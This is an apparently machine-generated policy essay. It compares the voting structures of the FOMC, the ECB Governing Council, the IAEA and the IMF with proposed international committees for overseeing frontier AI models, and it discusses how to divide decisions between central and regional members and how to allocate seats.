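# Federated committees with regional representation for governing frontier AI

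## Federated committees and the AI oversight bodies now proposed

A federated committee makes common decisions by the votes of central members, who hold office for the whole system and always vote, and regional members, who each come from one region or state. The best-known examples set interest rates. On the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) in the United States, officials in Washington vote alongside the heads of regional banks. On the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets rates for the euro area, officials in Frankfurt vote alongside the heads of the national central banks. Both bodies have more regional members than regional votes, so the regional members vote in a fixed rotation, but all of them attend and speak.

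During 2026, a growing number of governments called for international oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A federated committee could provide this oversight. Its regional votes and local data might make it better or stall it.

Regional representation could plausibly make AI oversight better or worse. Members from many regions may notice harms that a headquarters would miss, and a government will probably accept an unwelcome ruling more readily if it had a voice in it. But regional members may vote for their own region's interests, a few of them may combine to block the rest, and a committee that takes two months to reach a majority may decide after the model in question has gone on sale. Central banks have dealt with versions of these problems for decades, so they are worth studying even though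 setting interest rates has little else in common with governing AI.

### Who sits, who votes and what they decide

Nineteen people take part in meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Seven are the governors of the Federal Reserve Board, whom the US president appoints and the Senate confirms. The other twelve are the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. Each district's board of directors nominates its bank's president, and the Board of Governors must approve the choice (Bobrov, Kamdar and colleagues, 2025, *Do Local Economic Conditions Influence FOMC Votes?*). Twelve of the nineteen vote in any one year: all the governors, the New York president and four of the other eleven presidents. New York has a permanent vote because its bank plays a large part in the market operations through which the Federal Reserve steers interest rates. The committee aims for 2% inflation and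 the highest employment the economy can sustain, and its interest rate decisions apply to the whole country.

The ECB's 27-member Governing Council consists of the six members of its Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's 21 national central banks. It sets monetary policy, including interest rates, for all 21 countries. According to the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014, updated January 2026), the Executive Board members always vote. The governors of the five countries that rank highest by the size of their economies and financial sectors share four votes, and the other 16 governors share 11.

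| | FOMC | Governing Council |
|---|---|---|
| Central members, all with a vote | 7 | 6 |
| Regional members at the table | 12 | 21 |
| Regional votes at any one meeting | 5 | 15 |
| Total votes | 12 | 21 |
| Central members' share of the votes | 58% | 29% |

The ECB calls the two systems "very similar", and they are in form, but the balance of votes is nearly reversed. At the Fed, seven governors who agree can outvote all the Reserve Bank presidents. Kathryn Judge and Lev Menand, law professors at Columbia, note in *Regionalism and the Federal Reserve Banks* (2025) that this balance depends on the Board having all its seats filled. With two governors missing, each side has five votes. At the ECB, a simple majority is eleven if all 21 votes are cast, so the six members of the Executive Board always need the support of at least five national governors. People who want an AI overseer "like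 the Fed" are therefore asking for something quite different from people who want one "like the ECB".

Votes also matter somewhat less than a table of them suggests. The ECB reports that the Governing Council takes most decisions by consensus and that governors without a vote in a given month can still speak. Judge and Menand note that all twelve presidents on the FOMC share what they see and hear in their districts, and that a seat on the committee gives a president standing in the debate about monetary policy, much of which happens outside the meetings. So a state might value a seat even in years when it cannot vote, though it is much less certain that it would value the seat enough to accept a ruling against its own largest AI company.

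### Why each one is a federation

Congress founded the Fed in 1913 as twelve regional banks to ease many Americans' fear of any central power over the economy. At first each Reserve Bank decided for itself when to buy and sell assets such as Treasury securities, and Judge and Menand trace dysfunction in monetary policy and financial markets to that independence. The Banking Act of 1935 ended this independence. Congress set up the FOMC in something close to its present form instead of handing the decision to the Board in Washington, so the Reserve Banks kept a share in setting a common policy. In 1942 Congress gave New York, which had shared a vote with Boston, a vote of its own.

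Some of these choices have outlasted the reasons for them. The presidents of the Chicago and Cleveland banks vote more often than most of their colleagues, which Bobrov and colleagues attribute to the economic importance of the Ohio River Valley and of Chicago's factories and railways in the early twentieth century. The borders of the twelve districts have also not moved since the Fed's founding. An AI body that based its voting rules on the distribution of computing power in 2026 would also risk having outdated rules, and probably sooner.

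The euro area built its federation from existing national central banks, some of them centuries old, and each member had to give up its own interest rate. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set out the terms, the ECB opened in 1998, and eleven countries adopted the euro in 1999. Every national governor received a seat and one vote, whatever the size of the country. Governments probably would not have signed on any other terms. But the Governing Council grew with each new member, so in December 2002, when only twelve countries used the euro, it settled how to ration votes once there were more than 18 governors. That rule came into force in 2015, when Lithuania joined.

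A world AI overseer would start from a position much more like the euro area's than the Fed's, because its founders would be sovereign states, several of which already have regulators and AI testing institutes that no outside body could abolish. When the Fed's first design failed, Congress rewrote it by statute in 1935. A body that rests on a treaty has no legislature above its members, so changing its seats would need the consent of the governments that gain from the existing ones. The ECB's vote-rationing rule is a relevant precedent because members agreed to it long before anyone lost a vote under it.

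A bargain is also missing. A country that joined the euro gave up control of its interest rate in return for the currency. It is still unclear what a state with leading AI companies would get in return for submitting them to a committee.

### Variation, formulation and implementation

Judge and Menand distinguish three meanings of "regional", and the Fed is regional in all three. Regional policy variation means that officials in different regions carry out the same national programme differently, as when each Reserve Bank decides which banks in its district may open an account with it and which may have emergency loans. Regional policy formulation means that the policy is the same everywhere but regional officials help to make it, as the Reserve Bank presidents do on the FOMC. Regional policy implementation means that regional bodies carry out a policy, whoever made it, as the Reserve Banks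 do when they process payments, distribute cash and do economic research.

Judge and Menand want to reduce regional variation, and their main example shows why. A bank needs a "master account" at a Reserve Bank to reach the US payment system, which moves trillions of dollars a day, and each of the twelve Reserve Banks controls access to its own accounts. Custodia Bank, a state-chartered firm that planned to serve the cryptocurrency business, applied to the Kansas City Fed, which refused it after two years. Custodia sued, arguing both that the Board in Washington had interfered too much in the decision and that the Constitution should not allow a Reserve Bank to make the final decision. Judge and Menand think the rule suits the payment system badly. Once a bank has a master account, it makes no difference which Reserve Bank granted it, so they see little reason for twelve banks to apply twelve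 policies. They would move the decision to the Board, or at least let applicants appeal to it for a fresh hearing.

Frontier AI has similar on-ramps. If a developer needed approval from only one regional office before release, it could go to the most lenient, and the model would then be available over the internet almost everywhere. This is a strong argument against regional variation in deciding whether a dangerous model may be released, but a weaker one against variation on other matters. Judge and Menand's verdict depends on finance having become national and interconnected, while many AI questions are still local, such as whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in a country's own languages. For these questions, regional differences in rules may do no harm.

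A federated AI committee mainly raises a question of formulation, which is whether regional members should share in making a single set of decisions. It also raises a question of implementation, because a committee that relies on local data needs regional offices or national institutes to gather the data and check what developers do. Variation is mainly the alternative to shared decisions, since states can still set their own rules on questions that stay off the committee's agenda.

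Judge and Menand are enthusiastic about involving regions in formulating policy. They think regional voices counter groupthink, and that a policy gains legitimacy in regions whose officials helped to make it. They also expect regional implementation to protect against some forms of capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. A sceptic could accept all of this for the Fed and still doubt that it would apply to an AI committee. The twelve Reserve Banks are in one country under one Congress, and their presidents do not represent separate governments, as regional members of an AI committee might well do.

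### International AI oversight in December 2026

No worldwide body can yet order a developer to test a model or withhold it from release. Existing international efforts consist of declarations, a scientific panel, a series of UN meetings and one new organisation in Shanghai.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026) comes closest to asking for an oversight committee. The leaders and ministers who signed it want mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and help for countries in every region to gain access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they leave open who would sit on it, how it would vote and what it could order.

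The list of signatories has since grown. On 21 September it had 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. By 25 September the Turkish-language outlet Perspektif, in *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), put the number at 26, still without the United States or China. Britain had not signed by 22 September, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke that week of brokering a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

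Several of the same governments went further on evaluation in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine heads of state and government, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as signatories on 9 November. The signatories agreed to work on common standards for evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive results in one format and to share information about serious incidents. They set up no voting body, and on incident reports they went only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The evaluation work is the useful part for a federated committee, because its regional offices would have to send the centre results that are comparable across countries. The signatories want an existing network of national AI measurement bodies to help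 produce such results.

China has taken a separate route, the only one so far to have produced an organisation. On 16 July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders and describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation on AI and its "healthy, orderly development". Neither this document nor Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) explains how the members will vote or whether they can bind one another, so it is too early to call the organisation an oversight body, federated or otherwise. Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the September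 call, so the two camps overlap.

The United Nations has had the most success with its least demanding proposals. In February the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the impacts and risks of AI, and AP (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. In July all UN members were able to meet in Geneva to discuss the subject. The EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement on behalf of the EU, welcomed this as the first dedicated meeting of its kind.

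Then, in late November, a committee of the General Assembly split over a Russian draft resolution. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on the non-military uses of AI in development, and it addresses support for the panel and the dialogue. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026), which draws on a UN press release, reports 79 votes in favor, 57 against and 47 abstentions. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026), published on Russian state television's website, gives the same totals for and against, and in it a Russian diplomat presents the vote as a victory over Western resistance. The draft won a majority of the 136 states that voted for or against it, but about 43% of the 183 counted.

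The 57 were not a vote against international oversight as such. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the draft prejudged a separate UN process. Norway voted against, but its prime minister is first on the September list of leaders who want an international institution. The split does show how readily a text on AI becomes a contest between blocs when governments vote on it, and a committee with regional seats would probably draw its members from the same governments. Zambia abstained on the ground that poorer countries had no secure funds to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. A state that cannot pay for supporting staff would likewise gain little from a regional seat.

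Earlier in the week of that vote, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. A call for talks about a framework is still some way from a committee, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

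The summit gave good evidence that small states want a voice. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that they often have no chance to give their view on the rules that affect them. Guterres added that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. A brief that the scientific panel had published the day before also gave some support for the value of local data. It recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them, and an evaluator that works only in English would miss those failures.

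No known published proposal would give an AI body the voting system of the FOMC or the Governing Council. The closest borrowing from finance is an idea from Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former head of the central banks of Canada and England. He has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. Unlike the FOMC, that board coordinates financial regulators by consensus and has no rotating votes.

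The comparison with central banks is an analogy and needs testing at each step of the design. One weakness is that an AI committee may be unable to correct its mistakes. Interest-rate setters choose a number at scheduled meetings and can correct an error at a later one. If an AI committee wrongly allows a developer to publish a model's weights, the files needed to run it, copies will have spread long before the next meeting.

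## Deciding which AI questions belong to the committee

The FOMC votes on interest rates and asset purchases and sales, while other parts of the Federal Reserve handle payments, cash and bank supervision. The founders of an AI overseer would have to draw a similar line with much less experience. They should probably draw it before they argue about seats, because a committee with regional votes suits only some AI decisions.

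### The decisions an overseer would face

An overseer might write testing standards, set the thresholds above which a model faces extra rules, approve training runs and releases, respond to incidents, rule on inspectors' findings, and allocate access to the technology. No body does all of this today, so the frequencies and deadlines are rough estimates based on how developers work now.

| Decision | How often | Deadline | Can a later meeting undo it? | Where regions differ |
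|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate (for comparison) | 8 times a year | Fixed date | Mostly | Local prices and jobs |
| Testing standards | Yearly, plus small updates | Months | Yes, for future models | Languages and local uses |
| Capability thresholds | Once or twice a year | Months | Yes, for future models | How much risk to accept |
| Approval of a training run | 5 to 20 a year or more | Weeks | Partly | Income for the host state, risk for the rest |
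| Approval of a release | Dozens a year, or hundreds with updates | Days to weeks | Yes if the developer hosts the model, no if it publishes the weights | Exposure to misuse |
| Response to a serious incident | Unpredictable | Hours to days | The pause, but not the harm | The affected region knows first |
| Inspection findings | Several a year | Weeks to months | Yes, at some cost | Little in knowledge, a lot in stakes |
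| Access to benefits | Yearly | Months | Yes | Needs and ability to pay |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects oversight to concern five to ten companies, each able to make one or two frontier training runs a year, for a total of at most 20. Developers have sped up since 2024, so 20 may be too low, but a committee could still vote on each run.

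The committee could not vote on every change to a model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. If ten developers needed approval for every update, the committee would face about 500 decisions a year. Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model, including its research practices, its internal processes and the models it uses only in-house. One review per company per year would reduce the load to ten decisions or fewer. But the committee would then be approving a company's general practices, and might never look closely at a model that turns out to be dangerous.

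Incidents are even more numerous. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites an OECD monitor that counted about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, or about 22 a day. Very few would need an international response, but someone has to find them, and a committee that meets every six weeks cannot.

Whether a developer can undo a release depends on how it released the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. Companies that signed the Paris Declaration, published by Government.nl, committed to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, but only where they control the operations. They do not control weights that have been published. Even approving a training run carries some permanent risk, because thieves can copy the weights before any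 release. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had security likely to keep out criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone states.

### How far the interest-rate comparison holds

The comparison with the Fed is strongest on how far a decision's effects spread. Marriner Eccles, a chief architect of the Fed's 1935 reform, told a meeting of bankers that the effect of open-market operations "cannot be confined to a single district". Judge and Menand generalize this into a test under which no single Reserve Bank should have the final say on a decision whose effects will spread beyond one district. Some districts might be better off with a different interest rate, but the Fed sets one for all of them because modern financial markets would not sustain several. A frontier model sold in one region is just as hard to keep out of the others.

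Compute thresholds are the closest thing AI policy has to an interest rate, because a committee could raise or lower them on a schedule and members who disagree could settle on a number in between. Governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, so several have used the amount of computation in the training run as a stand-in for capability, with extra scrutiny above about 10^26 operations. The committee would need to adjust the threshold often. Ball notes that a threshold that covers only frontier developers today will soon cover small firms, and that many older thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Regional voting would probably work about as well here as it does at the FOMC, but lowering a threshold would not recall models that passed while it was too high.

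Model approvals fit the comparison much less well. A member who wants to raise interest rates by half a point and one who wants no change can agree on a quarter, but there is no obvious halfway point between allowing a model and refusing it. The committee then has to outvote a doubtful regional member or win the member over with a favour on something else. Attaching conditions to approval would restore some middle ground, because the committee could bargain over them. Belfield suggests that regulators who find a model unsafe could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

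Rotation is also riskier for AI models because each one comes up for approval only once. A Reserve Bank president without a vote this year will vote on much the same question in a later year, but a region that is out of the rotation when a model comes up cannot vote on it later. It therefore makes more sense for regional members to vote on rules, which last through several rotations, than on individual cases.

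A mistaken approval may be permanent, unlike a mistaken interest rate, so the committee needs extra protection against mistaken approvals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which designs a safety board for a single US project to build human-level AI, suggests simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for consequential ones that may be irreversible. In a federated committee, a supermajority requirement would also let a smaller group of regions block a decision.

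The most serious difference may be that an AI committee would lack an agreed goal. The Fed's published inflation target helps outsiders tell whether a regional member honestly disagrees or is favouring the home district. No comparable measure exists for whether a model is safe enough. The Fed did not start with a target either. Judge and Menand describe a long argument in which Marvin Goodfriend, an economist at the Richmond Fed, pressed for an explicit target and Donald Kohn, who became vice chair of the Board, doubted that it was good policy. Goodfriend's side won, which supports the case for regional research. An AI committee could start with something cruder, such as a published list of the kinds of help that no released model may give its users. Without such a standard, a vote to approve a model from the member's own region would always look suspect, even if it was right.

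Members would disagree about goals as well as facts. Every Fed district wants stable prices and plentiful jobs, but on AI, the World Internet Conference finds that technologically advanced countries concentrate on breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security, while developing countries put access, skills and local uses first. Better data would narrow many disagreements on the FOMC, but it would help less on a committee whose members have different goals.

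The evidence would also be harder to share. Regional members are useful partly because they can check a proposal against what people at home tell them. The evidence on a frontier model may include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, so a member might have to vote on material that experts at home aren't allowed to see. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers would likely raise the same objection.

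### What existing proposals would centralise

The September call, published by the President of Finland, asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. None of these functions amounts to deciding whether a particular model may be released.

Belfield's much more specific proposal borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safeguards for nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. An "IAEA for AI" would develop standards, monitor compliance and share access to AI's benefits. National regulators would still approve training runs and releases, the decisions that matter most to developers. The international agency would check that each country's regulator was following common standards.

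That division matters more because of the incentive to join that Belfield proposes. Countries that failed to comply with the agency's safeguards could not import the most advanced chips. A seemingly technical inspection finding could then cut a country off from frontier AI, so every government on the committee would care how its members voted on it. Belfield also describes an alternative from Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify whole jurisdictions instead of monitoring companies and data centres. This would mean fewer decisions, but in each one the members would be judging one another's governments.

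Inspections would also take a long time to start. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. A committee founded soon would have few inspection findings to vote on in its early years.

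The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, goes furthest towards a central authority. Its report proposes a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly and powers of coordination, deliberation, standard-setting and some oversight. Experts would handle routine risks, specialist bodies would handle sector-specific risks, and national representatives or heads of government would handle systemic ones. The report also proposes that states be able to act together to suspend hazardous research or halt a dangerous deployment. It does not specify who would order a halt, and elsewhere it recommends deciding by consensus. If halts also required consensus, the developer's home government could block one.

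*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would centralise only "those few functions which must be centralized", chiefly maintaining and clarifying the limits on AI research, development and deployment. A technical body would make quick decisions, and an executive council, at first only the United States and China, could veto any of them. Changes by the technical body would lapse after a time unless the council approved them. The council has no regional members, but the same procedure would suit a federated committee, with staff acting at once and members then deciding whether the action stands.

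In the Paris Declaration, governments and companies left oversight with "competent national authorities" and added rapid alerts to their shared work on testing and incidents. Most proposals, then, would centralise rules and information and leave decisions about individual models to states. The main exceptions concern emergencies and the most extreme systems.

### The case for one decision and the case for regional voice

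The argument for deciding centrally starts from the fact that a model's dangers cross borders. The signatories in Paris agreed that the development, deployment and impact of frontier models all cross borders. The World Internet Conference compares the result to a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave, because one country's regulatory gap can become everyone's risk.

Judge and Menand's objection to local control of Fed accounts also applies to frontier AI. In one case, the New York Fed refused The Narrow Bank an account because it saw "undue risk to the stability of the U.S. financial system", so a single Reserve Bank ruled on a danger to the whole country.

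This argument supports making a single decision, but regional members can help make it, as they do on the FOMC. Anyone who wants to exclude the regions would also have to argue that they have nothing useful to add.

Some questions plausibly belong to specialists rather than the committee. One is whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, since the answer is the same in Nairobi and Oslo. A regional vote on it would add politics to a laboratory result. But regions differ in how exposed they are to a model's risks. A model that is good at breaking into old industrial equipment is most dangerous to countries that still run their power grids on such equipment, and safeguards can fail in a language that the developer hardly tested. These differences affect how much risk is acceptable, which a laboratory cannot decide for everyone.

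Harm also tends to show up locally. The World Internet Conference cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024. Of these, 322 (about 3%) were attacks that affected several member states. The figures include cyberattacks that didn't involve AI, and the same tool may have been behind many separate incidents. Still, national authorities will usually see the damage first, even if its source is a model used everywhere.

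Regions can report plain facts without having a vote, and an overseer should collect those facts regardless of who votes. But Judge and Menand think it quite possible that voting improves the information regions provide. They cite economic research finding that people with real authority put more effort into learning things, and they suspect that the presidents' votes on the FOMC raise the quality of the Reserve Banks' research. The idea is reasonable, but they do not offer it as proven, and it would support a vote on thresholds much more strongly than a vote on test results.

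Some critics doubt that any central body could do the job. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports two common objections: AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and states do not agree about its risks the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield responds to the disagreement by arguing that testing will produce the missing evidence. That has happened to some extent, since many more governments now accept that there is a problem, but they have not agreed on who should deal with it. The objection about speed is harder to answer. Ball expects any expensive new capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, which would put it within reach of many more developers. A committee that holds back a frontier model may therefore be giving the world about a year to prepare, and taking six months to decide would use up much of that year.

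Ball proposes that a government license several private overseers, which would compete to certify developers. Certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits. This might work within one country, because the government could discipline an overseer that was too lenient. Across countries, no government has that authority, and developers could choose the most lenient regulator.

### A rule for sorting decisions

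Three tests would settle who makes most decisions. If one state can contain the effects, that state should decide. If it cannot, central staff should apply a rule the committee has already adopted, provided that the rule covers the case and a later decision could undo a mistake. The committee should vote on everything else, including the rules themselves.

| Decision | Committee votes on | Central staff decide | States decide |
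|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standards | The standard | Technical updates | Extra tests for local languages and services |
| Thresholds | Where they lie | Whether a model has crossed one | Rules for models below them |
| Training runs and hosted releases | New kinds of case, and appeals | All other cases, with conditions | Whether their own hospitals or schools use the model |
| Publishing weights above a threshold | Every approval | Temporary holds | Nothing alone |
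| Incidents | Whether to extend a pause | The first pause | Incidents within their borders |
| Inspections | Consequences of a breach | The facts | Access for inspectors, as agreed |
| Access to benefits | How to share it out | Payments and administration | How to use their share |

Under the row on weights, staff could hold a model on their own authority but could not clear it for release, because publication is permanent and a delay sets the developer back only a few weeks.

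Inspections divide in a similar way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that serious or repeated violations go to a multilateral enforcement body, much as the IAEA's Board of Governors can report a country to the UN Security Council. Inspectors would establish what happened, and a political body would choose the response, which could include export controls. Regional members should vote on the response but not on the facts, because a group of friendly governments could otherwise clear a developer that had plainly broken the rules.

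A known weakness of delegating to staff is that people make policy when they apply rules. The Fed's Board published guidelines on who could open an account at a Reserve Bank, but Judge and Menand find that the Reserve Banks still made important policy choices in individual cases. They suggest a fresh hearing on appeal, which would work here too if the committee took only a few appeals a year.

Staff may also stretch an old rule to cover something new. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed's chair, Ben Bernanke, began large purchases of mortgage-backed securities without a formal decision by the Board or the FOMC. Several Reserve Bank presidents objected to the lack of process, though not to the policy, and Bernanke promised to seek the committee's approval for significant changes in future. The regional members were useful because they noticed that a decision had bypassed them. Members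 of an AI committee would need regular reports on staff decisions so that they could notice this too.

Separating technical questions from political ones will also be difficult. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would have its board judge only whether a system is technically safe, not how governments use AI strategically, though it acknowledges that there is no clear line between the two. An international committee has even more reason to avoid strategic questions, since its members may be rivals. But refusing to let a country's leading company train a model has strategic consequences, whatever the reason for the refusal.

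Under this rule, the committee might vote about 20 times a year. It might vote once or twice each on standards, thresholds and access, and the remaining votes would be on publishing weights, breaches, appeals and extended pauses. That is two or three votes at each of its eight yearly meetings, which seems manageable. The count depends heavily on how many developers want to publish the weights of models above the threshold. If dozens did, the committee would have to raise the threshold, meet more often or hand some approvals to staff, and each choice would weaken a protection the rule is meant to provide.

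## Drawing regions and dividing the seats

The founders of a federated committee have to decide which states share a vote and how many votes each group gets. They could treat all states equally, or weight them by population, economic size, money paid in, computing capacity or exposure to harm. Each basis is defensible, and most governments will prefer the one that gives them the most influence.

### What each basis rewards

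Equal votes favour small states and follow the diplomatic custom of treating all states as equally sovereign. Weighting votes by population favours India, China, Indonesia and Nigeria. Weighting them by economic size favours rich countries, though the ranking of economies depends on the measure. The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, while China has the largest once economists adjust for local prices. Allocating votes by financial contribution helps fund the body but lets rich states buy influence.

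Allocating votes by computing capacity gives them to the governments that control access to data centres, whose cooperation the committee needs. It also rewards countries for building more data centres, which would work against the committee if one of its purposes is to slow an AI race.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a worldwide committee had 15 regional votes, as the Governing Council does, and divided them strictly in proportion.

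| Basis | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| Population | 0.6 | 2.6 | 11.8 |
| Economic size (market rates) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Computing capacity | 10.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

These are rounded shares of the world total, assuming every country is a member. The computing row uses an estimate from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection updated in November 2026, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. On a committee with 21 votes, the United States alone would have just over half.

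Exposure to harm has no row because there is no agreed measure of it. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) puts the number of countries where people use AI at nearly 150, but the number of users in a country is a poor measure of its exposure. A country with few users can still suffer a cyberattack on its power grid, and the heaviest users include the United States. Almost any state could argue that it is unusually exposed to some kind of harm.

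Exposure is still the best argument for giving seats to states with no AI industry. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) notes that the UN's advisory body on AI found 118 of 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, absent from seven major AI governance initiatives. The advisory body published its final report in September 2024, and the Geneva dialogue has since given every UN member a meeting to attend, though that is much less than a vote.

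### Formulas already in use

The ECB uses different formulas for interest rates and for its own finances. For interest-rate votes, the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) ranks countries by a score that is five-sixths their share of the euro area's GDP and one-sixth their share of the total balance sheet of the area's banks and similar institutions. A country with 2% of the GDP and 8% of the bank assets would score 3%. Rank determines only which group a country's governor joins, and every vote counts the same. When a 22nd country adopts the euro, there will be three groups: five governors sharing four votes, 11 sharing eight and six sharing three.

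On the ECB's capital, reserves and profits, national governors vote in proportion to the capital their central banks have paid in, and the Executive Board's votes have no weight. A "capital key" sets each central bank's share, based equally on its country's shares of the EU's population and GDP. Bulgaria, which joined the euro in January 2026, has a share of 0.9783%, according to *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026). Its governor has little say over the ECB's money but the same say over interest rates as the governors of Austria and Ireland. An AI body could likewise use one voting formula for safety rules and another for its budget.

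The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, allocates votes mainly by financial contribution. Under its Articles of Agreement, a member has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, the sum it subscribes. All members also share about 5.5% of the total votes equally. Around 190 members choose 25 executive directors. A few large members, including the United States, China and Japan, have a director each. The others form constituencies, some with more than 20 countries. The director must cast a constituency's votes as a block, so a member that disagrees with its partners cannot have its share cast differently.

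The European Central Bank's Governing Council considered constituencies for itself in 2002 and rejected them. The official reason, according to Howarth's *Euro Area Enlargement and European Central Bank Reform* (2009), was that governors would become legal representatives of a group instead of independent individuals. That objection would matter less for an AI committee whose members openly spoke for governments.

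The IAEA chooses its 35-member Board of Governors by both capability and geography. Under its statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced member from each of eight areas, such as Africa or the Far East, that is not represented among the ten. A conference of all members elects 22 more, with 20 of those seats reserved by area: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for South East Asia and the Far East.

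The statute doesn't say how to measure "most advanced", and governments have argued about it for seventy years. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the argument through the agency's archives. During the drafting, Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority to prove it, while Belgium thought that producers of nuclear raw material had a right to seats. In 1977 the United States wanted technology and financial support to count alongside geography, and Bangladesh replied that the Americans "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". A working group tested six formulas in 1988 and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group nearly agreed on the criteria but could not agree on how much weight to give each.

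Allocating seats by geography has caused trouble too. African and Middle Eastern states expected two elected seats in the first election, in 1957, under an unwritten understanding, but got one. In 1961 the conference voted to enlarge the Board partly for their benefit, then again elected no African candidate. As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without votes, which some members called "second-class membership". Under rotation, some members also take part without a vote, but this is easier to accept because every state takes its turn.

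The statute also names the eight areas without listing the countries in each, and no area group has to accept a new member. Kazakhstan tried for more than thirty years to join one before the Far East group let it in after the agency's 2025 conference. Twelve members still belong to no area, so they cannot stand for election. Some obstacles have nothing to do with nuclear technology. In 1998, the Arab members said they could accept any reform that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area. Founders of an AI committee should therefore assign every state to a constituency on the day it joins, and no constituency should be able to refuse a member.

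The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fund that helps developing countries comply. Article 10 of the treaty requires a balance of developing and developed countries on the fund's executive committee, and each group has seven seats. Donors and recipients therefore have equal weight, regardless of how many countries are in each group or how rich they are. To count as developing under Article 5, a country must, among other criteria, use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person per year.

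Equal blocs of givers and receivers would suit the part of an AI body that shares out access to the technology. Equal blocs would suit safety rules less well, because if host states (those with frontier developers or their largest computing clusters) formed one of the two, a handful of governments would have as many votes as all the others together.

### How national size shaped the ECB's formula

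In 2002 every euro area governor had one vote, which gave the largest countries reason to worry. The EU was about to admit ten countries, most of them small and poorer than existing members, and all were likely to adopt the euro eventually. Howarth cites a calculation that in a euro area of 27 countries, the smallest 17 would have a majority on the Governing Council while accounting for about 10% of the area's economy. The newcomers would probably also have higher inflation as their economies caught up, so their governors might want higher interest rates than suited France and Germany.

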